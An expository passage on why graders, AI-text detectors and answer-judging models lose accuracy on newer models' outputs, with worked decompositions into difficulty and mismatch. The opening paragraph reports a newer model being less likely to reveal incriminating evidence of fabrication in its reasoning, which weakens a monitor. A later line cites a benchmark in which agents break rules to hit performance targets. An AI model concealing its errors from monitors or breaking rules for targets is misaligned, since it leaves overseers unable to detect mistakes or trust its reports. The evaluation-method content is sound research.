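Even when the same grader is used for both models, it can become less sensitive if the newer model provides less evidence of its errors. The grader for fabricated facts depends on what the model's reasoning reveals, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. The measured rate of fabrication could therefore fall even if Astra makes things up as often as GPT-5.6 Sol does.

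### Conversations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

After checking the environment and the grader, the evaluator can examine the age of the proxy. OpenAI tested this with WildChat, the source of the public conversations from 2023 and 2024 discussed earlier. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

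The mean error with WildChat was 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 times for recent OpenAI conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would behave better in 64 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. This is quite good for conversations two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll note that about two-thirds of their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting.

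WildChat did much worse on tool-related behaviours, but a few very rare behaviours probably inflated the 37-fold difference that Sheahan and Carroll found, since the mean error across all misaligned behaviours in the same analysis was only 3.6-fold. The weakness itself is probably real, because the difference remained statistically significant under a scoring rule that allows for small counts.

These results don't transfer directly to the judge. In the WildChat test, recent models wrote the replies that OpenAI graded, and the old text supplied only the context. But when a judge built on 2024 answers is used on newer models, all the answers it grades come from models it wasn't built on. Old conversations could therefore be a fairly good proxy for what users ask but a poor one for what newer models write.

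### What swapping the conversations can measure

The comparison between 5.4→5.2 and 5.4→5.4 keeps the replying model and the environment fixed, so it isolates the effect of the conversations. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ in both capability and training, and each model's earlier replies are part of the conversations. The users also wrote at different times, and may have asked for different things because they had a different model. The comparison measures only the combined effect of these differences.

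Suppose the older conversations make some behaviour look half as common as it really is. GPT-5.4's greater capability may have attracted harder requests, or its training may have given its earlier replies a tone that leads users to push further. Either would produce the same factor of two. Using WildChat instead widens the gap between model generations, but the users, topics and training change along with capability, so it can't separate the effects of capability and training either.

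The errors from older conversations may also be small because the two model generations were close. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within a few months of each other, and people used both in the same chat product. Williams and colleagues' warning about sudden changes in what models can do applies here. OpenAI adds that people may use a more capable model differently after a major product change or a new tool release.

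### Checks to run before blaming the model

The order below puts cheap checks first and leaves the comparison between generations until the evaluator has corrected the faults that could distort it.

1. Write down the exact version of each model, the date, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, the reasoning setting and the tools. Treat anything missing from the older record as a possible cause of the failure.
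2. Count the cases behind each result and work out how large a difference chance could produce. If the gap is within that range, collect more data before explaining it.
3. Run one grader with one set of instructions over both sets of outputs. Check by hand a random sample from each, including replies that the grader passed, without knowing which model wrote them. See whether the result survives an adjustment for length.
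4. Check that the same filters produced both sets. A rule that removes personal details, long answers or files may affect one model's text more than the other's.
5. Collect the older model's outputs again with the newer set-up, and run the reading system on them. Subtract any change from the original gap. If the older model is no longer available, test the set-up on the newer model by comparing its test outputs with outputs from real use, and mark the older half of the check as missing.
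6. Give both models the same tool results where possible. Look separately at tasks in which a tool failed or the models took different routes.
7. Take at least two batches from the same model, several weeks apart. A gap between generations should be clearly larger than the gap between these batches.
8. Use the same questions or conversations for both models. If the inputs have to differ, keep the replying model fixed and swap the inputs to measure how much they matter.
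9. Record the gap that remains as the effect of the whole change of generation, with capability and training method still undetermined.

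## Retraining on the newer outputs: text detectors across 23 model versions

If some of the judge's drop remains after all these checks, the evaluator can build a second judge the same way from 2026 answers and test it on other 2026 answers. If the second judge does well, a judge of this kind can handle the newer answers once it has examples of them. If it does as badly as the first, more examples probably won't help much.

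### Difficulty and mismatch

Write $A(t,e)$ for the accuracy of a reading system built on outputs $t$ and tested on outputs $e$. An ordinary backtest gives $A(\text{old},\text{old})$, which was 80 per cent in the running example, and $A(\text{old},\text{new})$, which was 70. Retraining adds a third number, $A(\text{new},\text{new})$. Adding it to the drop and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets the evaluator group the terms in pairs:

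$$A(\text{old},\text{new}) - A(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{[A(\text{new},\text{new}) - A(\text{old},\text{old})]}_{\text{change in difficulty}} - \underbrace{[A(\text{new},\text{new}) - A(\text{old},\text{new})]}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The change in *difficulty* compares the accuracy of two detectors, each trained on the kind of outputs it is tested on. A negative change means the newer outputs are harder to detect, even for a detector trained on them. The *mismatch* is the accuracy the old detector loses on newer outputs because it was trained on older ones.

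If the retrained judge gets 78 per cent, the right-hand side is −2 − 8, so greater difficulty explains 2 of the ten points and mismatch explains 8. If it gets 71 per cent, difficulty explains 9 points and mismatch explains 1.

Difficulty does not measure the effect of capability, nor does mismatch measure the effect of training method. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing although the model solved hardly any more problems. If a judge still missed those wrong answers after retraining, the change in method would show up as difficulty. A more capable model might also start using a theorem that the older model never used. A judge could learn to check such proofs from new examples, and the gain in capability would then show up as mismatch.

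The split still makes some explanations less likely. A full recovery suggests that the newer model's mistakes are not too subtle for a judge of this size. If retraining recovers nothing, new phrasing or formatting is an unlikely cause, as long as the new training set was large enough for the judge to learn them. Both judges also need the same starting model, number of examples, questions and labelling standard. Giving the second judge twice as much data could by itself make the newer answers look easier.

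### Two sudden collapses

Text detectors suit this check well because the evaluator knows for certain which texts a model wrote. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each abstract. Every model got the same instructions to condense the abstract into bullet points and then expand those into a new abstract. They also converted quotation marks, dashes and similar characters to one plain form in all the texts, so that a detector couldn't rely on typography.

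Nakajima and Mizuno trained each detector from the same small language model, using 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. Only the source of the rewrites differed, so the comparison between detectors is fair in the sense above. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human abstracts, then measured the share of AI rewrites it caught.

Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9 per cent of its outputs. A more realistic test uses detectors trained only on the vendor's earlier versions. These still caught at least 85 per cent of outputs for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but they failed almost completely on the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Muse-Glimmer is the first model in Meta's Muse family whose weights anyone can download. The table compares these two failures with two changes of generation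 that had little effect on detection.

| New version | Caught by detector built on earlier versions (%) | Caught by detector built on the version itself (%) | Mismatch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 73.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer | 3.8 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 | 94.7 | 97.4 or more | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Llama 4 | 99.2 | 97.4 or more | 0.8 or less |

Each of the 23 detectors trained and tested on the same version caught between 97.4 and 100 per cent of that version's outputs. With this much training data, any two versions therefore differ in difficulty by at most 2.6 points, so nearly all of each collapse in detection comes from the mismatch between training and test versions.

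Detection held up through most releases and then collapsed at two of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI text gets steadily harder to detect as models become more capable. Muse-Glimmer is also unlikely to be the most capable model in the set, since it has 30 billion parameters and Meta presents it as a model that runs on a user's own device.

Detection rates also fell faster for some vendors than for others. A detector built only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. A detector built only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86 per cent of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

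Newer text seems to be different from older text more than it is harder to detect, because detectors built on newer versions often miss older versions' rewrites. If the newer text were just harder, a detector that could handle it should easily catch the older text. The detectors built on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates. The older version's detector caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the newer version's detector caught fewer than half of the older version's in 41.

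### When near-perfect scores hide difficulty

A detector that catches 99.9 per cent has almost no room to improve, so its score can't show whether one model's text is somewhat easier to detect than another's. Nakajima and Mizuno also ran a smaller version of the experiment, with about 400 training papers and two other ways of asking for a rewrite. They meant it as a check on their main result, but it also shows differences in difficulty. Each of the last two columns gives two numbers, the first for a detector built on the version itself and the second for one built on the vendor's earlier versions.

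| Instruction to the model | Median for detectors built on the version itself (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Muse-Glimmer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condense, then expand | 97.3 | 99.0, 10.2 | 84.6, 2.6 |
| Rewrite in academic language | 88.1 | 93.7, 5.8 | 77.1, 15.3 |
| Improve clarity and coherence | 75.9 | 95.1, 7.9 | 75.3, 7.1 |

When the detector had been trained on GPT-5's text, that text was easier to detect than the typical model's under all three instructions, by about 19 points under the last. An evaluator with only the detector trained on earlier versions would have seen it catch 7.9 per cent of GPT-5's text and might well have concluded that GPT-5 wrote almost like a person.

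Muse-Glimmer's text was harder to detect than the typical model's under the first two instructions. Its shortfall under the original instruction was 2.5 points with 3,164 training papers and 12.7 points with about 400. The difficulty of detection therefore depends on both the text and how much data the evaluator uses for retraining.

Muse-Glimmer may be hard to detect because it changes less when it rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how close each rewrite was in meaning to the original abstract, and Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 tied for the closest average match. A single detector trained on all 23 versions also missed these two most often. Two cases don't establish a cause, but a model that leaves more of a human text intact should be harder to detect, whether or not it is better at anything else.

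Nakajima and Mizuno tested a commercial detector that they couldn't retrain. They sent 400 rewrites from each model version to Pangram, which the AI conference NeurIPS used to screen some of its 2026 submissions. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It labelled 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human and 79.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's, with no significant trend by release date. Pangram may have done well on GPT-5 because its developers had trained it on GPT-5's text, but outsiders can't retrain it to find out. They also can't repeat the test, because the company retired that version of the product on 30 September 2026.

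### Distance between vocabularies

To find out where detectors would fail, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the words that the models used. For each version they pooled all the rewrites and calculated how often each word occurred. They then measured the difference between two versions' word frequencies, $P$ and $Q$, with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

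KL is the same divergence used in the preference-training formula, here with logarithms to base 2. The measure compares each version's word frequencies with the average of the two versions' frequencies. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common. For example, if two models use only the words "show" and "demonstrate", and one uses them equally often while the other writes "show" 90 per cent of the time, the divergence between them is about 0.15.

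The 23 versions form 253 pairs. The more two versions' vocabularies differed, the worse each version's detector did on the other's text, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The correlation was still −0.80 after adjusting for time between releases, vendor and rewrite length. Because the pairs share only 23 versions, Nakajima and Mizuno tested the result by shuffling the version labels 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as strong. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions where detection collapsed, were the two whose vocabulary was furthest from that of any earlier model by the same vendor.

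An evaluator can calculate this distance on the day a model comes out, without training anything. A large jump is a good reason to test the old detector before relying on it. But the calculation requires samples from the new model, so an evaluator can't do it before the release.

Vocabulary distance explains less than the correlation might suggest. A detector that learns from words will have trouble when the words change, so the distance is partly another measure of mismatch. Vocabulary might also stand in for something else that changed with it, such as sentence structure, and Nakajima and Mizuno say that the association doesn't establish causation.

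### What moved the vocabulary

Even if vocabulary changes caused both collapses, the evaluator would still want to know what changed the models' vocabulary. Preference training can do this, as Juzek and Ward's experiment suggested, but so could other training changes or greater capability.

A larger training run is an unlikely cause for GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Reasoning training seems a more likely cause, because every OpenAI version in the experiment from GPT-5 onward was a reasoning model and none of the earlier ones was. Including OpenAI's o-series reasoning models could have tested this explanation, but Nakajima and Mizuno left them out.

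*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) included them. Hao had seven OpenAI models write 400 essays each on two public prompts from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors used only how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an old language model, so they had little in common with those of Nakajima and Mizuno. Hao also used a different performance measure, the *AUC*, which is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

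There was again a sharp break between two groups of models. A detector trained on essays from any one of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini had an AUC above 0.8, and often above 0.9, on essays from the other four. Detectors also transferred well between o4-mini and GPT-5, but they performed poorly across the two groups.

The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini fell on the same side of the break as GPT-4, so reasoning training in general is probably not enough to explain it. A more likely explanation is some change that o4-mini and GPT-5 share, perhaps a later form of that training or new data. Since o4-mini is a small model, the break doesn't simply separate the most capable models from the rest. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about o4-mini or GPT-5 for outsiders to narrow the explanations much further.

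A change in settings could also explain why detection collapsed at GPT-5. Nakajima and Mizuno ran GPT-5 and its successors with OpenAI's default settings and a higher token limit that left room for reasoning. The temperature was 1.0 for every version, but the amount of reasoning before the answer also changed at GPT-5. They ran Muse-Glimmer with the same temperature and token limit as Meta's earlier models, so a change in settings is a less likely explanation for the second collapse. Meta and OpenAI train their models differently, so the two collapses may well have different causes.

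### Proxies that kept working

Some much older proxies have held up well. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier only on text from GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and tested it on five newer open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Its average AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.950 for classifiers built on each newer model's own text, despite several years of progress in both scale and training.

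The classifier measured how predictable each text was to another language model and how varied its short word sequences were. Garcés Arias and colleagues think these two measurements mostly reflect *decoding*, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Common procedures discard unlikely tokens. Top-$k$ sampling, for example, picks only from the $k$ most probable. When the researchers ran five open models over human writing, about 18 per cent of the human-chosen tokens fell outside the models' top 10, and 8 per cent fell outside the top 50. A model that uses such a cutoff cannot write the excluded tokens at those points, however good its training was.

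If this explanation is right, the proxy survived because the property the classifier measured didn't depend much on capability or training method. The evidence is mixed, though. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated new text with procedures that exclude fewer of the words people use. For Qwen2-7B, this made the text harder to detect and lowered the AUC by up to 0.14 for one type of classifier. For GPT2-XL, the results depended on the procedure and the classifier, and some of the changes made detection easier. The researchers describe transfer between models as consistent with a decoding explanation and say that separating the possible contributions needs more work.

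The experiment also favoured the proxy. The researchers pooled text from the same 53 decoding settings for every model, including some that produce obvious repetition, so the old and new texts shared any traces those settings left. In ordinary use, developers change decoding settings as well as models.

OpenAI's 2019 detector, also built on GPT-2 text, did far worse. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested it, it caught a median of 0.1 per cent of the rewrites. The stricter measure only partly explains this, because the detector's median AUC was just 0.55. Still, the choice of measure matters a great deal when comparing studies. RADAR, another public detector, had an AUC of 0.898 on Llama 4's rewrites but caught only 17 per cent of them when it could wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of human abstracts. An evaluator should therefore compare the old and retrained systems at the threshold that people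 will use.

Proxies may also last longer when the reading system's task depends on what a text contains. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict from a model's internal activity whether its response was harmful. Collecting labelled responses from every new model is expensive, so they tried using another model's responses instead. They tested all six pairings of source and target among three models, from the Qwen, Llama and InternLM families. The substitution lowered F1 by at most 0.055. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of flags that were correct.

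The labels may have transferred because instructions for building a weapon are harmful however a model words them. The result shows that an evaluator may be able to use labels from another developer's model. But the three models were of similar size and came from roughly the same period, so the result doesn't show whether labels from 2024 would work for a model from 2026.

### A recency trend that came from the training data

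A detector can also appear to get better or worse with newer models because of which models its training data covered. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) collected English and Russian texts from 38 language models. With training data this varied, removing a whole family of models hardly changed a detector's F1 on text from that family. The largest loss was 0.011, for DeepSeek.

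The same researchers trained other detectors to mark the AI-written passages in texts that mix human and AI writing. One detector's F1 rose by 0.11 for each year later the writing model was released. Tolstykh and colleagues call this apparent rise in detectability an artifact, because the oldest models in the test were also the smallest open ones and the training data contained relatively little of their text. The detector's F1 was between 0.29 and 0.50 on the small models where it did worst, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 on leading commercial models.

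The bias could just as easily go in the opposite direction. A detector trained on plenty of text from 2023 and little from 2026 would show declining accuracy over time, and an evaluator might attribute the decline to the newer models' capability. Before fitting a trend, the evaluator should count the training examples from each model and, where possible, retrain with equal numbers.

Tolstykh and colleagues also compared two detectors built on different language models. The detectors' rankings of how hard each model was to detect agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.40 across 28 models. Difficulty measured with one reading system may therefore be a poor guide to difficulty with another, so the evaluator should retrain the system they plan to use.

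### The cost of pooling old proxies

A single older model may not represent the next one, so an obvious precaution is to use many. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of combining all 23 versions. They first ran the 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. They also trained one detector on a mixture of rewrites from every version.

The 23 detectors together caught at least 98.6 per cent of every version's rewrites, but wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. Each detector made few mistakes, and the mistakes added up. If they had been independent, the total would have been

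$$1 - 0.99^{23} \approx 20.6\%,$$

so the overlap between them kept the number down somewhat. A journal using this system would still accuse about one honest author in eight.

The single detector wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. A detector built on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6 per cent. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained the single detector on every available rewrite instead of one per paper, but it still missed an average of 37.9 per cent, ranging from 10.7 to 74.7 per cent depending on how they split the papers.

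A better compromise was to keep the 23 detectors and raise their thresholds until the whole system wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of human texts. It then missed 16.4 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Hao's single detector, trained on essays from all seven models, did very well on each, which suggests that pooling can lose little accuracy when the task is narrow. But Hao tested it on only 100 human essays, far too few to measure a false-flag rate near 1 per cent precisely.

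Those systems had all been trained on outputs from the newest model. A backtest has to forecast from older outputs, and using a larger pool of them helped in only one of the two collapses. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions from the three vendors caught 26.7 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites, practically the same as one trained on OpenAI's versions alone. For Muse-Glimmer, adding the other vendors' versions raised the share caught from 3.8 to 42.5 per cent. This cut the mismatch from about 94 points to 55 on the same test text, so the size of the mismatch depends on which older outputs the evaluator chose as the proxy.

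The closest match to a new model may also come from a competitor. The detector built on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5 per cent of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month, while the GPT-4 detector caught 0.2 per cent of those by GPT-5.4. Evaluators choosing a proxy should compare vocabularies across vendors and not assume that the same company's previous model is the best stand-in. They should also report a pooled system's results separately for each version, because the single detector missed a third of the newest model's rewrites even though its median miss rate was 2.8 per cent.

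## Matching released models on capability: judges trained on older responses

A detector can rely on word choice, so a change of vocabulary is enough to make it fail. A judge of mathematics answers has to tell right from wrong, so its accuracy seems more likely to depend on the capability of the model that wrote them. Singh and colleagues tested such judges on newer models' answers and measured how often each of those models was right. With both measurements, an evaluator can try to match released models on capability, so that any remaining difference in the judge's accuracy suggests an effect of training method.

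Singh and colleagues used two sets of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Nine open chat models answered each question 20 times. The researchers classed four of these models as weak and five as strong, and used the weak ones to represent the older generation. Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The weak and strong test sets cover the same questions, so the strong models' answers don't come from harder problems.

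The judges were fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B or Mistral-24B on explanations GPT-4o generated when comparing the answers in each pair. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the explanations with correct verdicts. DPO trained the judge to prefer those explanations to ones with wrong verdicts, and a combined recipe (SFT+DPO) used both objectives at once.

Each judge reads every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. In the $A(t,e)$ notation used for the detectors, with the training answers first and the test answers second, the main measures are

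$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= A(\text{weak},\text{strong}) - A(\text{weak},\text{weak})\\
\text{RefreshAdvantage} &= A(\text{strong},\text{strong}) - A(\text{weak},\text{strong})\\
\text{BackCompatibility} &= A(\text{strong},\text{weak}) - A(\text{weak},\text{weak})
\end{aligned}$$

FutureProof measures the gap an ordinary backtest finds, and RefreshAdvantage measures the mismatch. BackCompatibility measures how much an evaluator gains or loses on older answers by switching to the newer judge.

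### A loss in every case

The table covers DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training. The results are in percentage points and are calculated from the accuracies in the paper's appendix.

| Judge | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
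| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 3.6 points on average. Retraining on strong answers always helped, by 4.1 points on average and 7.6 at most. Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO in their discussion, but their appendix shows that it belongs to Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO. The loss was smaller in the other direction. On weak answers, judges trained on strong ones were 1.1 points behind judges trained on weak ones, and three of them were ahead.

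Each test set has about 2,500 pairs, so the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points from chance alone, and several of the smaller true differences could easily be zero. The consistent sign is better evidence than any single value, although the nine results aren't independent because they share questions and answers.

On MMLU-Pro, with results reported for two of the three judges, the losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points and the gains from retraining were 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that newer answers cause more trouble in mathematical reasoning than in questions that mostly test knowledge.

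A judge's accuracy can fall more on new questions than on answers from new models. The Mistral-24B judge trained on strong answers with SFT+DPO scored 81.3 per cent on fresh answers to questions from its training set and 71.1 per cent on unseen questions. That 10-point drop is larger than any FutureProof value in the table. An evaluator who tests a judge with old answers to familiar questions and new answers to unfamiliar ones could therefore find a large gap unrelated to the models that wrote the answers.

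### Splitting one result into difficulty and mismatch

Here are the accuracies behind the largest retraining gain, along with those of the same judge before any training.

| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | Tested on weak answers (%) | Tested on strong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| Built on weak answers | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Built on strong answers | 58.8 | 60.9 |

The backtest gap is 53.3 − 56.7, or about −3.5 points. The change in difficulty is 60.9 − 56.7, or +4.1, and the mismatch is 60.9 − 53.3, or 7.6. So

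$$-3.5 = 4.1 - 7.6.$$

With suitable training, the strong models' answers were easier for this judge to assess than the weak models'. So the drop can't be mainly due to mistakes too subtle for a judge of this size to catch.

The split depends on how the judge was trained as well as on the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, retraining recovered only 0.3 of the 4.2 points lost, so almost the whole gap counts as difficulty. With DPO, retraining the same model recovered 7.0 points, more than the 5.5 it had lost. An evaluator who tried only SFT could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the newer answers were too hard for Llama-3.1-8B. Across all nine cases, the change in difficulty averages +0.5 points and ranges from −3.9 to +4.1.

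The retrained Ministral judge gained 7.6 points on strong models' answers and 2.1 points on weak ones. Getting used to strong answers doesn't explain the gain on weak ones, which may have come from the strong answers being better training material. That leaves 5.5 points of improvement specific to strong answers.

The untrained judge also did worse on strong answers, by 4.7 points, which training on weak answers can't explain. The average gap for the three untrained judges was 3.5 points, almost the same as the average after training on weak answers. That training apparently failed to close a gap that already existed. The strong models' mistakes may be harder to notice without training on strong answers, or the base models may have been more familiar with text like the weak models'.

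I would expect a difference in wording alone to hurt judges about equally in both directions, as it did for most of Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors. Here the mismatch was 4.1 points from weak to strong and 1.1 points from strong to weak.

 

Capability could explain that asymmetry if judging strong answers takes skills that also work on weak ones. The asymmetry is only weak evidence for this, because better training material of any kind would produce the same pattern.

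Further training of an old judge is a poor substitute for training a new one when the aim is to measure mismatch. Singh and colleagues gave the DPO judges trained on weak answers one more pass of training on strong answers. On unseen questions, the extra pass recovered 3.3 of 7.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral-24B and nothing for Ministral-8B. These figures are in the appendix; in the text, Singh and colleagues describe the remaining advantage of a fully retrained judge as close to zero for two of the three. An evaluator who relied on the judges given the extra pass would have mistaken much of the mismatch for difficulty.

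### Two groups with nothing between them

On DeepScaleR, the weak models solved 17 to 26 per cent of problems in a single attempt and the strong models solved 42 to 50 per cent, with no model in between. There was also a gap on MMLU-Pro, where the weak models scored 34 to 43 per cent and the strong models scored 56 to 69 per cent.

The gap makes the grouping robust, since any dividing line between 26 and 42 per cent produces the same two groups. But to see the effect of training method at equal capability, an evaluator needs an older model and a newer one that solve about the same share of problems. These groups contain no such pair, a problem statisticians call a lack of *overlap*.

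The groups differ in other ways too. The strong models are generally newer, and they range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while the weak ones range from 7 to 9 billion. The models come from four developers, who used different data and post-training. Singh and colleagues wanted to measure how long a judge stays useful, so it makes sense to let everything change together, as it does in practice. But their results can't show which change hurt the judges' performance.

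Qwen-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B come closest to a controlled pair. They have the same developer and nearly the same number of parameters, but the older model is in the weak group and the newer one is the lowest scorer in the strong group, so size alone doesn't separate the groups. Success was at least 16 points higher for Qwen-2.5-7B than for Qwen-2-7B, and rose by at most 8 more points for the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, which is also in the strong group.

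This pair rules out parameter count as an explanation, but capability and method still change together, because whatever Qwen's developers did differently also made the model better at mathematics. Compute may also have changed, since developers often train a newer model of the same size on more text. A judge trained only on Qwen-2-7B's answers would still be worth testing on Qwen-2.5-7B's. Singh and colleagues pooled several models in each group and don't report this comparison, but they published their code and data. Each model gave both right and wrong answers to more than half of the DeepScaleR questions.

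Release date can't substitute for a capability score, because behaviour doesn't change in one direction from release to release. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. On this benchmark, safety worsened in four of nine successor models, though only the declines for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance.

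### An older large model against a newer small one

Newer training methods tend to make models with a given number of parameters more capable, so a large older model may solve about as many problems as a small newer one. For example, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B.

The two models also used similar amounts of pretraining compute. A common estimate is $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B had 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B had 15 trillion, so the totals are

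$$6 \times 70\times10^{9} \times 2\times10^{12} = 8.4\times10^{23}$$

and

$$6 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 15\times10^{12} = 7.2\times10^{23}.$$

If a judge trained on the older model's answers does much worse on the newer model's, even though both models solve the same share of problems, greater capability as measured by that score can't explain the drop. The likely cause is the training method's direct effect on the text. If the judge does equally well on both models' answers, this effect is probably small, and capability becomes a better explanation for failures on larger new models.

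The match leaves several things uncontrolled:

- **Size.** The older model has almost nine times as many parameters. It may know more obscure facts, for example, and so make a different kind of mistake.
- **Which problems each model solves.** Equal scores can hide different failures, so matching question by question is safer. With 20 attempts per question, the evaluator can keep the questions on which both models have similar success rates.
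- **Distillation.** A small new model may have picked up the style of a large new one without its success rate. This still counts as an effect of method, but the evaluator might wrongly credit it to, say, reinforcement learning.

When an evaluator searches many models for a pair with equal scores, some of the matches will be due to chance. The evaluator should choose the pair using one set of questions and confirm the match on another.

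### Several sizes from one release

The evaluator can instead hold the training method roughly constant by building a judge on answers from a small model and testing it on answers from a larger model in the same release. Any increase in the judge's errors then mostly reflects scale, including whatever capability the extra scale brought.

Models released together don't always have the same training. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' list of models, the three smallest Qwen 1.5 models were pretrained on 2.4 trillion tokens and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones on 4 trillion. The smallest Qwen 2 model was pretrained on 12 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 7 trillion. The eight Pythia models, designed for studying the effects of scale, were all pretrained on 0.3 trillion. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that without further training, Pythia models did no better than chance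 on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so these models would give a mathematics judge few correct answers to read.

If the developer distilled the small model by training it on the large one's answers, the two will write alike, and a judge trained on the small model's responses will transfer unusually well to the large model's. The evaluator would then underestimate how much scale changes the text. The two models would also differ in training method, because the small one learned by imitation and the large one may have learned by reinforcement learning. Before using a model family this way, the evaluator should check its documentation for the teacher models, token counts and post-training stages at each size.

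The two designs work well together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge built on a small old model picks the wrong answer in 20 per cent of that model's pairs, 24 per cent of pairs from a large old model, and 31 per cent of pairs from a small new model that solves as many problems as the large old one. Scale under the old method then adds four percentage points to the judge's error rate, and the change of method at equal success adds seven. Testing a large new model as well would show whether scale raises the error rate more under the new method than under the old.

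### Six models in a regression

An evaluator who can't find good matches might try to separate the causes statistically. Take six invented models. Three made with the old method have capability scores of 40, 45 and 50, and three made with the new method have scores of 60, 65 and 70. The evaluator measures the judge's error rate $E$ on each and fits

$$E = a + bC + cN + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the capability score, $N$ is 0 for the old method and 1 for the new, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The coefficient $b$ estimates the extra errors per point of capability under a fixed method, and $c$ estimates the effect of the new method at fixed capability.

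The trouble is that $C$ and $N$ rise together. The squared deviations of $C$ from its mean add up to 700, those of $N$ add up to 1.5, and the products of the two deviations add up to 30. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{30}{\sqrt{700 \times 1.5}} \approx 0.93.$$

The *variance inflation factor* is the number of times by which this correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient, compared with predictors that don't correlate at all:

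$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.857} = 7.$$

Standard errors are the square roots of variances, so they are about 2.6 times larger.

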